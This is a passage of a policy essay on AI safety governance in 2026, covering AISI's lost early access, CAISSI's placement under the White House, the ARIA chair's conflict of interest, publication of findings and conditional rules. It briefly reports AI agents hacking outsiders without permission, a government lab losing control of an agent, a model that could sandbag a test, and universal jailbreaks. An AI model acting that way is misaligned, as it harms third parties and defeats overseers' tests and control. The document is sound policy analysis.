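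Anthropic appears to have complied. It made Mythos 5.1 available only to a set of American organisations, did not give it to AISI, and said it was working with the US government to extend access to partners in other countries. Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

The American reason was understandable, because officials will want to repair federal networks before more people have a model that can find unknown flaws in them. AISI's test incident in July had also shown that a government laboratory can lose control of an agent. But giving a few dozen vetted scientists in an allied government access to a model is very different from releasing it, and AISI's results could have helped the Americans learn what to fix.

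The order of testing matters because launch dates don't usually move. Suppose a developer has a model ready four weeks before launch and the American review takes the first three. AISI then has one week, which is too little time to attack the safeguards properly. If the review takes all four weeks, AISI cannot test the model before release, even though nobody has formally refused it access.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, so developers could again give AISI their models before release. Neither the White House nor the two companies immediately commented, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

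Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 when the first report appeared, so AISI probably went without that model for more than 17 days. AISI has since published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra, but only after OpenAI had released the model, so the results don't show how early AISI received it.

The immediate damage was small, but AISI learned that a developer's goodwill does not guarantee access. The developers did not need a legal order to stop sharing, and Britain had no legal means of making them continue. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should do more work that doesn't depend on early access, such as helping private British firms become trusted testers. That work would be useful, but ministers would still not learn from it what an unreleased American model can do.

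### The American testing framework

The September request may have been connected to a voluntary framework for testing frontier models that the administration finalised in August. It is hard to tell because the White House had not published the framework when CBS News reported on it on 10 September, and it's unclear whether it has done so since. CAISSI has a role in the tests, which take place before developers deploy a model, but that doesn't show which models qualify, how long a review lasts or what happens after a bad result.

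Some secrecy would be reasonable. Publishing the exact tests could help developers train models to pass them, and publishing classified ones might reveal what the government fears most. Neither reason applies to the basic procedure, so the public could safely know whether a developer is supposed to wait for the government's answer and whether allied institutes can test at the same time.

Publication matters more for a voluntary framework than for a law. A regulator can take a company to court for breaking a law, but the pressure to keep a voluntary promise comes mainly from customers, journalists and politicians, who can't complain about a breach if they don't know what the company promised.

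### How CAISSI came under the White House

CAISSI belongs to the Commerce Department, but the White House has gradually taken over much of its direction. Around April 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In October, Reuters, citing The Information, reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. Cairncross's office also asked developers to keep new models from AISI.

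A White House official gave coordination as the reason, saying that problems in working with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI. The concern is legitimate, because a memo that has to pass through NIST and then the Commerce Department may take too long. If testers find that a model can attack water companies, the people who can call the chief executive need to know the same day.

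The centre was also poorly placed to direct its own work. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days, according to ABC News. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. Some people therefore hope that closer ties to the President will bring the centre more influence and perhaps a budget larger than $10 million.

Critics worry that the White House could alter or tone down CAISSI's findings to please the technology industry. The President has political reasons to want good news about American models and bad news about Chinese ones. A scientist who reports directly to the President's advisers may feel this pressure even if nobody gives an improper instruction. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding.

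However, the centre has stopped publishing its research, which makes such a change harder to detect. In August, members of Congress started asking why the reports on how safely AI systems performed had suddenly stopped, and the administration has not explained. The centre may have good reasons, such as the sensitivity of recent cyber results, or it may have lost too many staff.

CAISSI could brief the White House quickly without being supervised by it, just as weather forecasters warn the President about hurricanes without his advisers managing the forecasts. The administration's reason supports a fast channel for urgent findings, and perhaps a White House official assigned to receive them. It is a weaker reason to let the recipients supervise the scientists.

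### ARIA's chair and Anthropic

People can also influence public research through their other jobs. Matt Clifford was the founding chair of ARIA, the British agency that funds the Safeguarded AI programme, and a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister. On 2 September 2026 Anthropic announced that he was joining the company. He became managing director of international affairs, responsible for relations with governments outside North America (Stan, *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, 2026). He planned to keep his ARIA post.

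On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest". She asked how officials had assessed the conflict, what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic, and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal (keeping a person out of the decisions concerned).

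Clifford decided on 6 September to step down from ARIA and announced it the next day, saying he did not want his new role to become a distraction. The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. Onwurah said questions remained, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

The government replied on 18 September. Chris McDonald, the minister responsible for ARIA, said officials had learned of the job on 31 July and agreed restrictions in August. Clifford could not take part in decisions that could benefit Anthropic or use information from ARIA to help the company. After he resigned, the minister let him remain as chair until 6 November under stricter terms, including a ban on new partnerships between ARIA and Anthropic (McDonald, 2026). ARIA had to report to the department every two weeks on how it was applying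 the restrictions.

McDonald gave fairly full answers to the questions about process and ordered a review of how his department handles conflicts. He did not say whether any conflict would be too serious for recusal to resolve, which was Onwurah's most important question. His letter also described the assessment in general terms without including it, so MPs could not judge its reasoning.

Recusal works well when a conflict concerns one contract, but badly for the chair of an agency that funds a lot of AI research, because so many of the agency's decisions could help or harm Anthropic. A new programme on AI safety might support a method that Anthropic already uses, and one on cheaper chips might lower its costs. If Clifford had recused himself from all such discussions, ARIA would have been without its chair for many decisions, and he would still have known about plans he had discussed before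 he took the job.

Nobody has shown that Clifford favoured Anthropic or passed on confidential information. But officials knew about his conflict of interest a month before the public did and judged it manageable. That judgement lasted less than a week once MPs were able to question it.

### When should findings stay secret?

Publishing some findings would help attackers. If AISI published a working jailbreak before the developer had fixed it, thousands of people could use it the same day. In biology, even a short summary can be risky. An attacker who read that one model is good at a particularly difficult laboratory step would learn which model to use and which step to worry about. Anthropic also gives a commercial reason for secrecy, saying that details of its computing and training could help competitors.

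Scientists make mistakes, and other people can't find them in work they haven't seen. AISI published the weaknesses of its Zero Energy test along with the result, so readers could decide how much to discount the result. If AISI had announced only that two models had broken into a secure network, outsiders would have had to accept or reject the claim as a whole.

METR's first report from inside Anthropic, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), shows the drawbacks of redaction. METR spent over eleven weeks at the company, interviewed staff about fifteen times and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement, a combined index of test scores, put the increase at 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers'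 models, the figure fell to 1.4.

METR suggests that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models. Readers would want to see the rest of the evidence before choosing between these explanations, but Anthropic redacted more than half of what METR had found most informative. METR took no payment and could say publicly how much was missing, so readers have no particular reason to distrust it, but they still have to take its overall judgement partly on trust.

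Selective publication can mislead people even if every published report is accurate. Suppose an institute tests 20 models and finds serious problems in six. It publishes all 14 clean results, but developers persuade it to withhold four of the six bad ones. The public then sees serious problems in two of 16 models, or about 13%, when the true rate is 30%.

One remedy is to let a trusted outsider read the full report and judge the redactions. METR did this in March 2026 with Anthropic's report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4.6 model would sabotage the company's work. METR (2026) assessed the scope of the redactions and whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for them. This gave readers an outside opinion on the decision to withhold text they could not see. A government institute could ask a university scientist with security clearance to do the same for its own secret reports.

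Another remedy is to delay publication, which suits flaws that developers can fix. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing the details. The deadline gives the maker a reason to hurry, and customers eventually learn what was wrong. Delay would not work for a biological recipe, which stays dangerous however long the institute waits. The institute could still publish how it ran the test, how many people or attempts it used and how sure it was of the result.

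### Protecting the scientists

Ministers and officials created AISI and CAISI, and their successors can move, rename or close them without asking the legislature. Establishing a research body in law would make that harder. The law could set the body's purpose, specify who may direct its work and require it to report to the legislature, without giving it any power over companies. Britain did this for official statistics in 2007, when Parliament set up a statistics authority that is directly accountable to it. But ARIA also has its own Act of Parliament, and this did not stop its chair from taking a job at Anthropic. A British law would also not have affected the White House's request in September.

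A fixed term would help CAISI keep a director for longer than a few months, if the President respected it. In August 2025 President Trump fired the commissioner of labor statistics, Erika McEntarfer, hours after a weak jobs report, about a year and a half into her four-year term. A fixed term protects a director better if the law also limits the grounds for dismissal, because otherwise it mainly makes a dismissal more embarrassing. American presidents have long disputed such limits.

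Publication rules look more promising, because they cost little and make other kinds of interference easier to notice. British statisticians announce release dates in advance, and ministers can see most figures no more than 24 hours early, which leaves very little time to suppress a bad one. AI testers can't always set dates in advance, but an institute could publish a basic record of each test within 90 days. The record would name the model, the type of risk and the dates of access, and say whether the developer had requested changes. If the result had to stay secret, the record would say why. Tests with secret results would still be counted, so Congress could tell whether CAISSI had stopped testing or only stopped publishing.

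Developers might refuse to lend models on these terms. A record of dates and topics reveals little, so they would probably accept that more readily than a right for AISI to publish whatever it likes. The record would be worth requesting first.

If the government had disclosed Clifford's planned job and the proposed restrictions in August, MPs could have objected before he started. Scientists who test models, as well as board members, should disclose shares in AI companies, recent employment and job offers. Institutes should also disclose what they receive from developers, including computing credits and money for grants. Disclosure lets other people decide how much weight to give the work, although it doesn't remove a conflict of interest.

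Limits on moves to industry are the hardest to get right. An evaluator who hopes to join OpenAI has a reason to judge its models leniently. Britain normally bars its most senior officials from lobbying the government for two years after they leave, but departing AISI scientists would mostly want to do research, not lobby. Developers are the main employers for people with their skills, so a two-year ban on working in the industry would deter many from joining AISI.

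A narrower rule would have fewer drawbacks. Scientists would have to tell AISI as soon as they began talking to a developer about a job, and would immediately stop testing that developer's models. After leaving, they could join the company but could not deal with AISI on its behalf for a year. The idea should be familiar to the companies, because OpenAI's protocols for its outside assessors already include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. The rule would be awkward for small teams. AISI may have only two or three people who know how to run a particular test, and if one of them is talking to Anthropic and another to OpenAI, some tests will be delayed.

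## Should governments make rules before the science is settled?

Governments that make rules early may aim them at the wrong danger. In 2023, many people worried about chatbots that would tailor political arguments to each voter. A ban on tailoring would have achieved little, because AISI later found in experiments that it makes arguments hardly more persuasive. But governments that wait may act only after the harm is done. A late rule may be useless against an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The International AI Safety Report, a review of the research by experts from many countries, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma".

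### What a research body can't decide

Better research makes the dilemma easier, but it can't settle how much risk is acceptable. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has dealt with this question for decades. It treats a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year as roughly the most that a worker should face, but sets the limit at 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. An explosion would be just as deadly to either group, but workers are paid and have some choice about being there. The difference between the limits is therefore a judgement about fairness, which engineers can't measure.

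The same goes for AI. Suppose AISI could show that releasing a certain model would add a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that closes a region's hospitals for a week. Ministers would still have to weigh this risk against the model's benefits to medicine and business, and decide whether people who never use it should bear the risk. Two ministers could accept AISI's estimate and still disagree about the release, and no further test would show which was right.

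Specialists call the first job risk assessment and the second risk management. AISI does risk assessment. It makes some value judgements in doing so, such as how sure it needs to be before it warns anybody, but voters can't remove its scientists if they dislike the result.

### The case for building evidence first

In September 2024, California's governor was deciding whether to sign SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of the state's current frontier AI law. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024), 17 academics argued that if lawmakers want "highly committal policy", the evidence for the risk should meet a high standard, because a major law based on a poor understanding of the danger could do more harm than good. They also pointed out that no solid evidence supported the computing thresholds that American and European rules used to decide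 which models to cover. The governor vetoed the bill five days after the paper came out, for similar reasons.

In July 2025, Bommasani and 19 other scholars published a fuller version in the journal *Science*, which Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025) announced. It contains less about holding laws back and more about how governments can get the evidence they lack. The scholars recommend that governments:

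- encourage developers to test models before release and to work with outside testers, who should disclose how much time and access they had and whether the developer paid them;
- require large developers to reveal more about their safety practices, to the public as well as to officials;
- collect reports of harm after release, as the US government does for cyberattacks;
- protect independent researchers from bans and lawsuits when they test models in good faith;
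- strengthen defences that would be worth having anyway, such as more secure software;
- help scientists to work out what they agree on.

The fourth measure deals with developers' terms of service, which can obstruct research into misuse. Researchers often have to jailbreak a model to find out how easily criminals could misuse it, and doing so usually breaks those terms. In May 2024, 350 researchers and campaigners asked for legal protection for this work.

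The *Science* article also recommends measuring marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with tools such as a search engine. Uplift studies measure this directly, and their results support the scholars' concern about hasty laws. A lawmaker who had read only AISI's study of written virology plans might have voted for very different rules from one who had read only the more cautious laboratory trial.

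It is hard to decide what counts as a high standard of evidence. Health officials usually want randomised trials, while economic policymakers also accept theory and forecasts. Nobody can run a randomised trial of losing control of an AI system. If a high standard requires having seen the harm happen, evidence for the worst risks will meet it only when it's too late to prevent them.

### The reply: people can demand evidence forever

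Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell replied to the 2024 statement in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (February 2025), before the *Science* article appeared. They agree that evidence is indispensable, but worry that a government will find it harder to get if it insists on having it before acting.

Supporters of early rules cite tobacco as their main precedent. In 1965, a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence" that it was justified. British researchers had published strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer in 1950, but cigarette packets in Britain carried no health warning until 1971. Tobacco companies could delay rules without proving that smoking was safe, because they could keep the question open by asking for more studies.

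The comparison with tobacco is useful but imperfect. By 1965, researchers could count the smokers who had died, whereas most of the catastrophes people fear from frontier AI have not happened, so a person who asks for more evidence may be sincerely unsure. The leaders of AI companies also warn about their products in public, which tobacco executives did not. The two cases are more alike in that the companies hold much of the evidence.

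When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Casper and colleagues also quote legal advice that warns businesses against recording dangers in writing, because the documents could turn up in court. A company that follows this advice will have less evidence of harm to hand over, whether or not its product is safe. Companies also influence academic research. In one survey, most computer science professors had taken money from a large technology company or worked for one. Five of the 17 academics behind the 2024 statement had business ties that it did not list, although the *Science* article did list such ties.

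Casper and colleagues then make a distinction that makes the question much less contentious. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, while process regulation governs how they go about it. With food, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Weak evidence can be a good reason to delay a ban, but it is a poor reason to delay a label, because the label is how people find out what they are eating.

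They list 15 process rules that would produce evidence whatever the risk turns out to be. Developers would have to register their frontier models, have outsiders assess them, report incidents and record how they would shut a model down. Courts could compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors. By their count, in February 2025 the EU had nine of the 15 rules in full and five in part, while Britain had one, AISI.

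### How much do they disagree?

| Question | *Science* article | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Encourage it | Require it, including by outsiders |
| Disclosing safety practices | Require it | Require it |
| Reporting incidents | Build a reporting system | Require it |
| Protecting independent researchers | Give them legal protection | Make developers document any protection they offer |
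| Using computing power to decide which models a rule covers | Don't rely on it alone | Fine for process rules |

The two sides want nearly the same laws in the near term. A developer that hates paperwork would get little comfort from either.

Bommasani's group and Casper and colleagues differ about who should bear the consequences of a mistake. Bommasani's group thinks the computing thresholds have little science behind them. Casper and colleagues admit that computing is a poor proxy for danger, but say that if the only duty is to register the model, the worst result of a badly chosen threshold is that a company fills in a form unnecessarily. That seems right for registration, but it becomes less convincing as duties are added, because an independent assessment of a frontier model takes weeks and uses experts who are in short supply.

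Disagreement is sharper over substantive rules, but even there the two papers are close. The 2024 statement calls for strong evidence before passing a law that commits the government to a course of action. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can justify waiting, but they don't think it always does.

Outside universities, views are much further apart. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in 2024 that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand AI's marginal risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), Consumer Reports and other groups wrote to the leaders of the US Senate in September, asking the government to set binding safety standards now, make independent audits compulsory and leave states free to go further. They consider the summer's incidents enough evidence to justify these measures.

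The incidents show that agents can attack outsiders without permission, and that the public may learn of it late. This strongly supports making incident reports compulsory. But legislators can't tell from the incidents which technical standard would have prevented the attacks, and AISI thinks many of the relevant techniques are too new to write into a rule.

A weakness of process rules is that reports don't stop attacks. If the reports reveal a serious danger, lawmakers still have to agree on, draft and pass a response, which can take years, as it did with Britain's rules for household devices.

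### Rules that wait for a test result

A conditional rule removes much of this delay. Lawmakers decide now what will happen if a test later shows a particular capability, and until then the rule requires little of developers beyond testing. Companies' safety frameworks and the EU's code of practice already contain such thresholds, but the companies mostly set their own. Bommasani and colleagues proposed a public blueprint that would match possible findings to policy responses.

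A major advantage of a rule that takes effect only when AI models reach a dangerous capability is that people don't have to agree on when that will happen. Someone who thinks models capable of dangerous hacking are decades away has little reason to object to a rule that won't apply until then, and the rule would still protect people in time if such models arrived next spring.

Here is how one might work. Suppose Parliament is worried about models that can break into well-defended networks while human defenders are watching. It passes a law with four parts:

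- **Test:** An approved laboratory gives the model 20 attempts at a practice network with a live security team.
- **Trigger:** The model succeeds at least three times.
- **Consequence:** For six months, the developer may offer the model only to customers whose identity it has checked, and may not publish the weights. Hospitals and water companies get access first, so that they can find and repair their own weaknesses.
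- **Expiry:** The restriction ends after six months unless ministers renew it and explain why to Parliament.

Three successes may sound arbitrary, but scientists can work out what the choice implies. If a model's true success rate is 5%, the chance that it succeeds at least three times in 20 independent attempts is one minus the chances of zero, one and two successes:

1 − (0.358 + 0.377 + 0.189) ≈ 0.08

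So the rule would restrict such a model about 8% of the time. A model with a true success rate of 30% would trigger it about 96% of the time. If Parliament lowered the trigger to a single success, the rule would restrict the stronger model almost every time, but it would also restrict the weaker one 64% of the time.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad an attack would be and how much businesses would lose while waiting for a model that was already safe to use. Statisticians can supply the percentages, but Parliament should choose between them because that choice is a matter of risk management.

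The rule would still work only as well as the test. It would miss a model that detects the test and underperforms, and it would miss any danger nobody had thought of. The practice network would also need replacing as models improve, so it would be sensible for the law to state the test's purpose and let a regulator update the details.

Progress can also be too abrupt for a government to wait for the first warning before drafting rules. On AISI's Zero Energy range, OpenAI's models went from never succeeding to always succeeding, and AISI reported no model in between whose partial success could have given governments time to prepare.

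A rule can trigger incentives instead of restrictions. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposes thresholds for the automation of AI research. A company that passed one would get incentives to move computing power and staff from the risky activity to safety work or to new uses of existing models. IFP thinks AI could still improve much faster than it does today under this scheme. The proposal is more attractive to companies than a halt, but the incentives would have to be very large to compete with the rewards of having the best model.

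### Two panels that don't recommend policy

Governments also need a shared account of what scientists know. Two international groups provide one, and both avoid telling governments what to do.

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and is chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel. The writers have full control of the content. They review existing research instead of testing models themselves.

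The first edition, from January 2025, handled uncertainty partly by sorting the risks. Fraud, sexual images of people who had not consented, biased decisions and breaches of privacy were already harming people. The evidence was less complete for mass job losses, AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and the report described how experts disagreed about them. Describing the disagreement is more useful to a minister than averaging the experts' guesses, because if half of them think a risk is negligible and half think it is grave, the average is a view that nobody holds.

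The second edition concluded that AI systems at the time were not capable of escaping human control, but were improving at relevant skills such as working autonomously. Five months later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. This was far from a permanent loss of control, but a reader in August would have wanted a newer assessment. The team publishes shorter updates between editions for this reason.

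The UN's group is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February, with the United States voting against. No more than two members may come from the same country. Each year the panel must write a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary of the evidence and present it to a UN meeting on AI governance. Its work does not cover military uses.

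Avoiding recommendations makes agreement easier. China and the United States are unlikely to want the same rules, but their scientists might agree on how well a model can hack. The UN panel has the wider membership, which should help with countries that took no part in the Bletchley summit. The drawback for both groups is that a government can welcome their reports and then do nothing.

### AISI's letter to the Prime Minister

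On 29 November 2026, AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent Prime Minister Andy Burnham a four-page letter about the risks of advanced AI. Burnham read parts of it to a committee of MPs the next day and published it that afternoon. Unlike the two panels, AISI was advising one politician who was about to make a decision.

The letter makes claims of quite different strength. Some are measurements, including AISI's estimates of how quickly models' cyber capabilities are doubling, according to *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026).

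The letter also reports that developers are using AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this is speeding them up. One piece of evidence, according to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), was that OpenAI had valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. This shows how heavily OpenAI relies on the agents, but it's weaker evidence of faster progress, since expensive agents may waste a lot of computing and the figure comes from OpenAI.

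On safety, the directors told Burnham that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model always acts as its developers intend, and no reliable evidence that current techniques will be good enough for much more capable systems. To defend these claims, AISI needed to establish only that nobody has shown the techniques will work, not that they will fail. AISI has also found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, which supports these claims.

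The main conclusion is a forecast, which the Prime Minister read out and Byrne (2026) quotes in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The directors "believe, though remain highly uncertain", that human oversight and control could fall behind what AI is able to do if development continues as it is. They were also highly uncertain whether AI could build more capable AI without human involvement (recursive self-improvement).

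These warnings are honest but hard to use. "Believe", "highly uncertain" and "could" are three hedges, and a reader could take the sentence to mean a 5% chance or a 60% chance. British intelligence analysts avoid this problem with a fixed scale, on which "likely" means 55–75% and "highly unlikely" means 10–20%. AISI could use the same scale, which ministers already know, giving a wide range if necessary and saying which finding would change its estimate.

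Within hours, public accounts of the scientists' tentative forecast had dropped some of its uncertainty. Burnham read out the passage on recursive self-improvement, then added in his own words that the prospect appeared to have "come a lot closer in recent months". A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), attributed that phrase to AISI's letter. The government's announcement stated as fact that "the world is approaching a dangerous tipping point".

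Burnham also told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. This is worrying, but he gave no totals. Reports can rise because attacks increase or because organisations start looking for signs of AI.

### The four guardrails

In the same session, Burnham set out four principles for an international agreement, which the Prime Minister's Office calls guardrails:

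1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks with governments and the public, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
4. AI is a force for good, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The second and third follow most directly from the evidence. If nobody can show that today's safety techniques will work on stronger models, governments need to know what developers are seeing, and they need an independent check on it. Both sides of the academic dispute would support this. Politicians still have to decide how much to tell the public and how thorough the checks should be. Burnham suggested that the experts might work inside the companies.

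The first guardrail, that humans should stay in control of AI, is a value that most people would agree with, but AISI can't derive it from a test. AISI can say that no developer can currently guarantee such control. If governments took the guardrail literally, they would have to withdraw every frontier model now on sale. Burnham presumably means that control should be good enough, so somebody has to decide how much is enough for a chatbot and how much for an agent that runs a power grid.

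The fourth is mostly a political judgement. Research can show that a model would help criminals, or how far open models trail the best closed ones, but not whether the benefits of open models to universities and small companies are worth that risk, or which uses of AI count as good.

Burnham wants countries to adopt the guardrails in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. AISI is to publish details of proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December. The British summit is in November 2027, and Burnham admitted that the world couldn't wait that long. Cyber capabilities that double every five months would double more than twice in the meantime.

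So far, the guardrails are not binding. The Prime Minister's Office asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation. It also promised to pass a bill requiring essential services to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. Under that bill, a water company would have to tell the government if an AI agent broke into its network, but the agent's developer would not.

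Byrne, the MP who questioned Burnham about AI, asked whether the companies would comply with the guardrails, given how much of an evaluator's evidence Anthropic had recently redacted. Burnham replied that some people in the companies had told him intervention was needed, but he did not say what would happen to a developer that breached a guardrail. The compact could settle this with a conditional rule. For example, governments might agree that if independent experts find a model designing and training its successor without human direction, its developer must stop that work until the experts are satisfied that people can still intervene. The United States and China could sign such a rule even if they disagreed completely about how soon it would apply.

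## Should research bodies be given legal powers?

Independent experts can find out whether a model is designing its successor only if the developer lets them look. In Britain and the United States, the developer can refuse. A legislature that wants to change this, or to defend it, has three designs to choose from:

- A voluntary body studies whatever developers agree to share, as AISI and CAISSI do.
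- A body with a right of access can demand models and information by law, but can't fine a company or stop a release.
- A combined body both studies models and enforces rules on them, as the EU AI Office does.

### The case for each

The British government has so far relied on a voluntary body, AISI. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in September that AISI's job is to understand the most advanced systems, work with developers before they release models and give ministers independent evidence.

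The best argument for this design is that a developer may show trusted scientists things that no law would have listed. During the 2025 work on biological safeguards, OpenAI let AISI see its monitor's reasoning and exempted the testers from bans. A law drafted in 2023 would probably have mentioned neither, and a company compelled to cooperate might have handed over only what the law required.

Aviation partly supports the case for keeping legal powers away from research bodies. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, asked pilots to report their own mistakes. Many pilots didn't trust an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA took over collecting the reports and began removing the names. NASA has since received about two million reports. However, the FAA normally waives the penalty for a pilot who breaks a rule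 by accident and reports it to NASA within ten days. So pilots report to NASA partly because it can't punish them and partly to avoid being punished by the FAA.

Supporters of a legal right of access worry that developers may stop cooperating voluntarily. In 2024, Computer Weekly reported that a House of Commons committee was concerned that AISI couldn't get some models before release, despite what developers had agreed at Bletchley Park. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, wanted the next government to be ready to legislate quickly if regulators turned out to lack the powers they needed. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argued the same year that companies should have to give AISI their models, training data and documents. In 2026, AISI went 17 days without early access, which supports the case for a legal right more strongly than either of these earlier arguments.

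A legal duty can also help a developer that wants to cooperate. When the White House asked Anthropic to keep new models from AISI, the company could not cite a British legal obligation to share them. If sharing had been compulsory, it could have answered objections from a rival, an investor or an official more easily.

A body that combines research and regulation can act on its findings faster. AISI's testers have to persuade somebody else to act on a dangerous result, and that person has to understand the test. In a combined body, the people who ran the test can help write any order that follows. The government also has to recruit only one team of specialists, which is an advantage because few people are good at this work.

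Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights has asked for a new oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the entire AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). The main risks in its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), are discrimination, loss of privacy and the lack of a remedy for people whose rights an AI system has harmed. A body with that remit would spend much of its time on ordinary products, so to deal with frontier models it would have to borrow AISI's scientists or hire its own.

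### Researchers who can enter a factory

American workplace safety law is the closest precedent for a right of access. In December 1970, one act created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets and enforces rules, and the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which does research. They are in different government departments. The U.S. Code (2022) covers inspections, citations, penalties and research in separate sections, and NIOSH cannot issue citations or penalties.

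NIOSH has a legal right to enter workplaces. The research section of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, published on govinfo, lets the health secretary inspect workplaces and question employers and employees under the same provisions that OSHA's inspectors use. The secretary delegates this work to NIOSH's director. If an employer turns NIOSH's researchers away, the researchers can ask a court for a warrant.

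NIOSH's researchers don't need to suspect anyone of breaking a rule. For example, the act requires yearly studies of how long-term or low-level exposure to industrial materials and stresses affects ageing workers. An inspector investigating one company would seldom have reason to collect such evidence. With a similar right, AISI could examine how a new jailbreak affects every leading model without accusing any developer of wrongdoing.

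If NIOSH finds that a substance is potentially toxic at the concentrations people work with, and no standard covers that substance, the law also requires the health department to immediately inform the Labor Department, which includes OSHA.

OSHA can then take years to act on a recommendation from NIOSH. In 1974 NIOSH recommended a limit of 50 micrograms per cubic metre of air for silica dust, which scars the lungs. OSHA adopted that limit in 2016. In the intervening 42 years, many employers could legally expose workers to more dust than NIOSH considered safe, even though the government's researchers had the access they needed and had given OSHA their recommendation.

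A delay like that would be even worse with AI, because a finding about a model may be out of date within months, while the danger of silica has not changed since 1974. NIOSH also had a regulator to report to, which AISI lacks for frontier models. A right to enter premises would be less useful to AISI, because the computers that run most frontier models are in other countries.

The 1970 act did not protect NIOSH much either. In April 2025 the health department sent layoff notices to most of NIOSH's staff, though it later revoked many of the notices.

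### Investigators who can only recommend

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American air accidents. Its staff can enter a crash site, take away wreckage, examine records and issue subpoenas, which a federal court will enforce. They cannot ground an aircraft or fine an airline. The board sends recommendations to the FAA and others, and says the recipients have adopted more than 80% of them.

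Two features of this system would be worth copying. The Transportation Department, which includes the FAA, must reply in writing within 90 days to each recommendation addressed to it, even if it rejects the advice. Ninety days would be far too long before a model launch, but a developer could reasonably be required to reply to AISI within five working days and explain any refusal. American law also bars people from using the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which makes it less risky for a manufacturer's engineers to be candid. Manufacturers and airlines lend their engineers to the board's investigations, although the board could subpoena them.

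The analogy with the NTSB is weaker before an accident. NTSB investigators arrive after a crash, which is hard to hide, but an AI agent may break into a network without anyone noticing. An AI version of the board would need compulsory incident reports; otherwise, it could investigate only what companies chose to reveal. The board's advice is also influential because the FAA can ground aircraft if it agrees with the board. Without a regulator to back AISI, developers might adopt only its cheap recommendations.

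### Food scientists who don't decide

The European Union set up its food safety authority, EFSA, in 2002, after the mad cow disease crisis damaged trust in official advice. EFSA estimates the risk from a pesticide or food additive, and the European Commission and member states decide whether to allow it.

In July 2023, for example, EFSA reported no critical areas of concern about the weedkiller glyphosate, although it listed some gaps in the data. The member states did not reach the required majority for or against renewing its approval, so the Commission renewed it for ten years. Opponents of the decision knew which politicians to blame, and could criticise the science separately.

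Since 2021, companies have also had to notify EFSA of the safety studies they commission to support an application. A company that gets a bad result can no longer drop the study and submit a better one without EFSA knowing. A similar rule could require AI developers to register their safety tests, which would make it harder for them to publish only the favorable results.

EFSA gets its evidence without a right of entry because companies need approval to sell a new pesticide in the EU. Frontier models need no approval, so developers have no comparable reason to submit evidence. EFSA's reviews can also take years, and most of the models would be obsolete by then.

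### The Atomic Energy Commission

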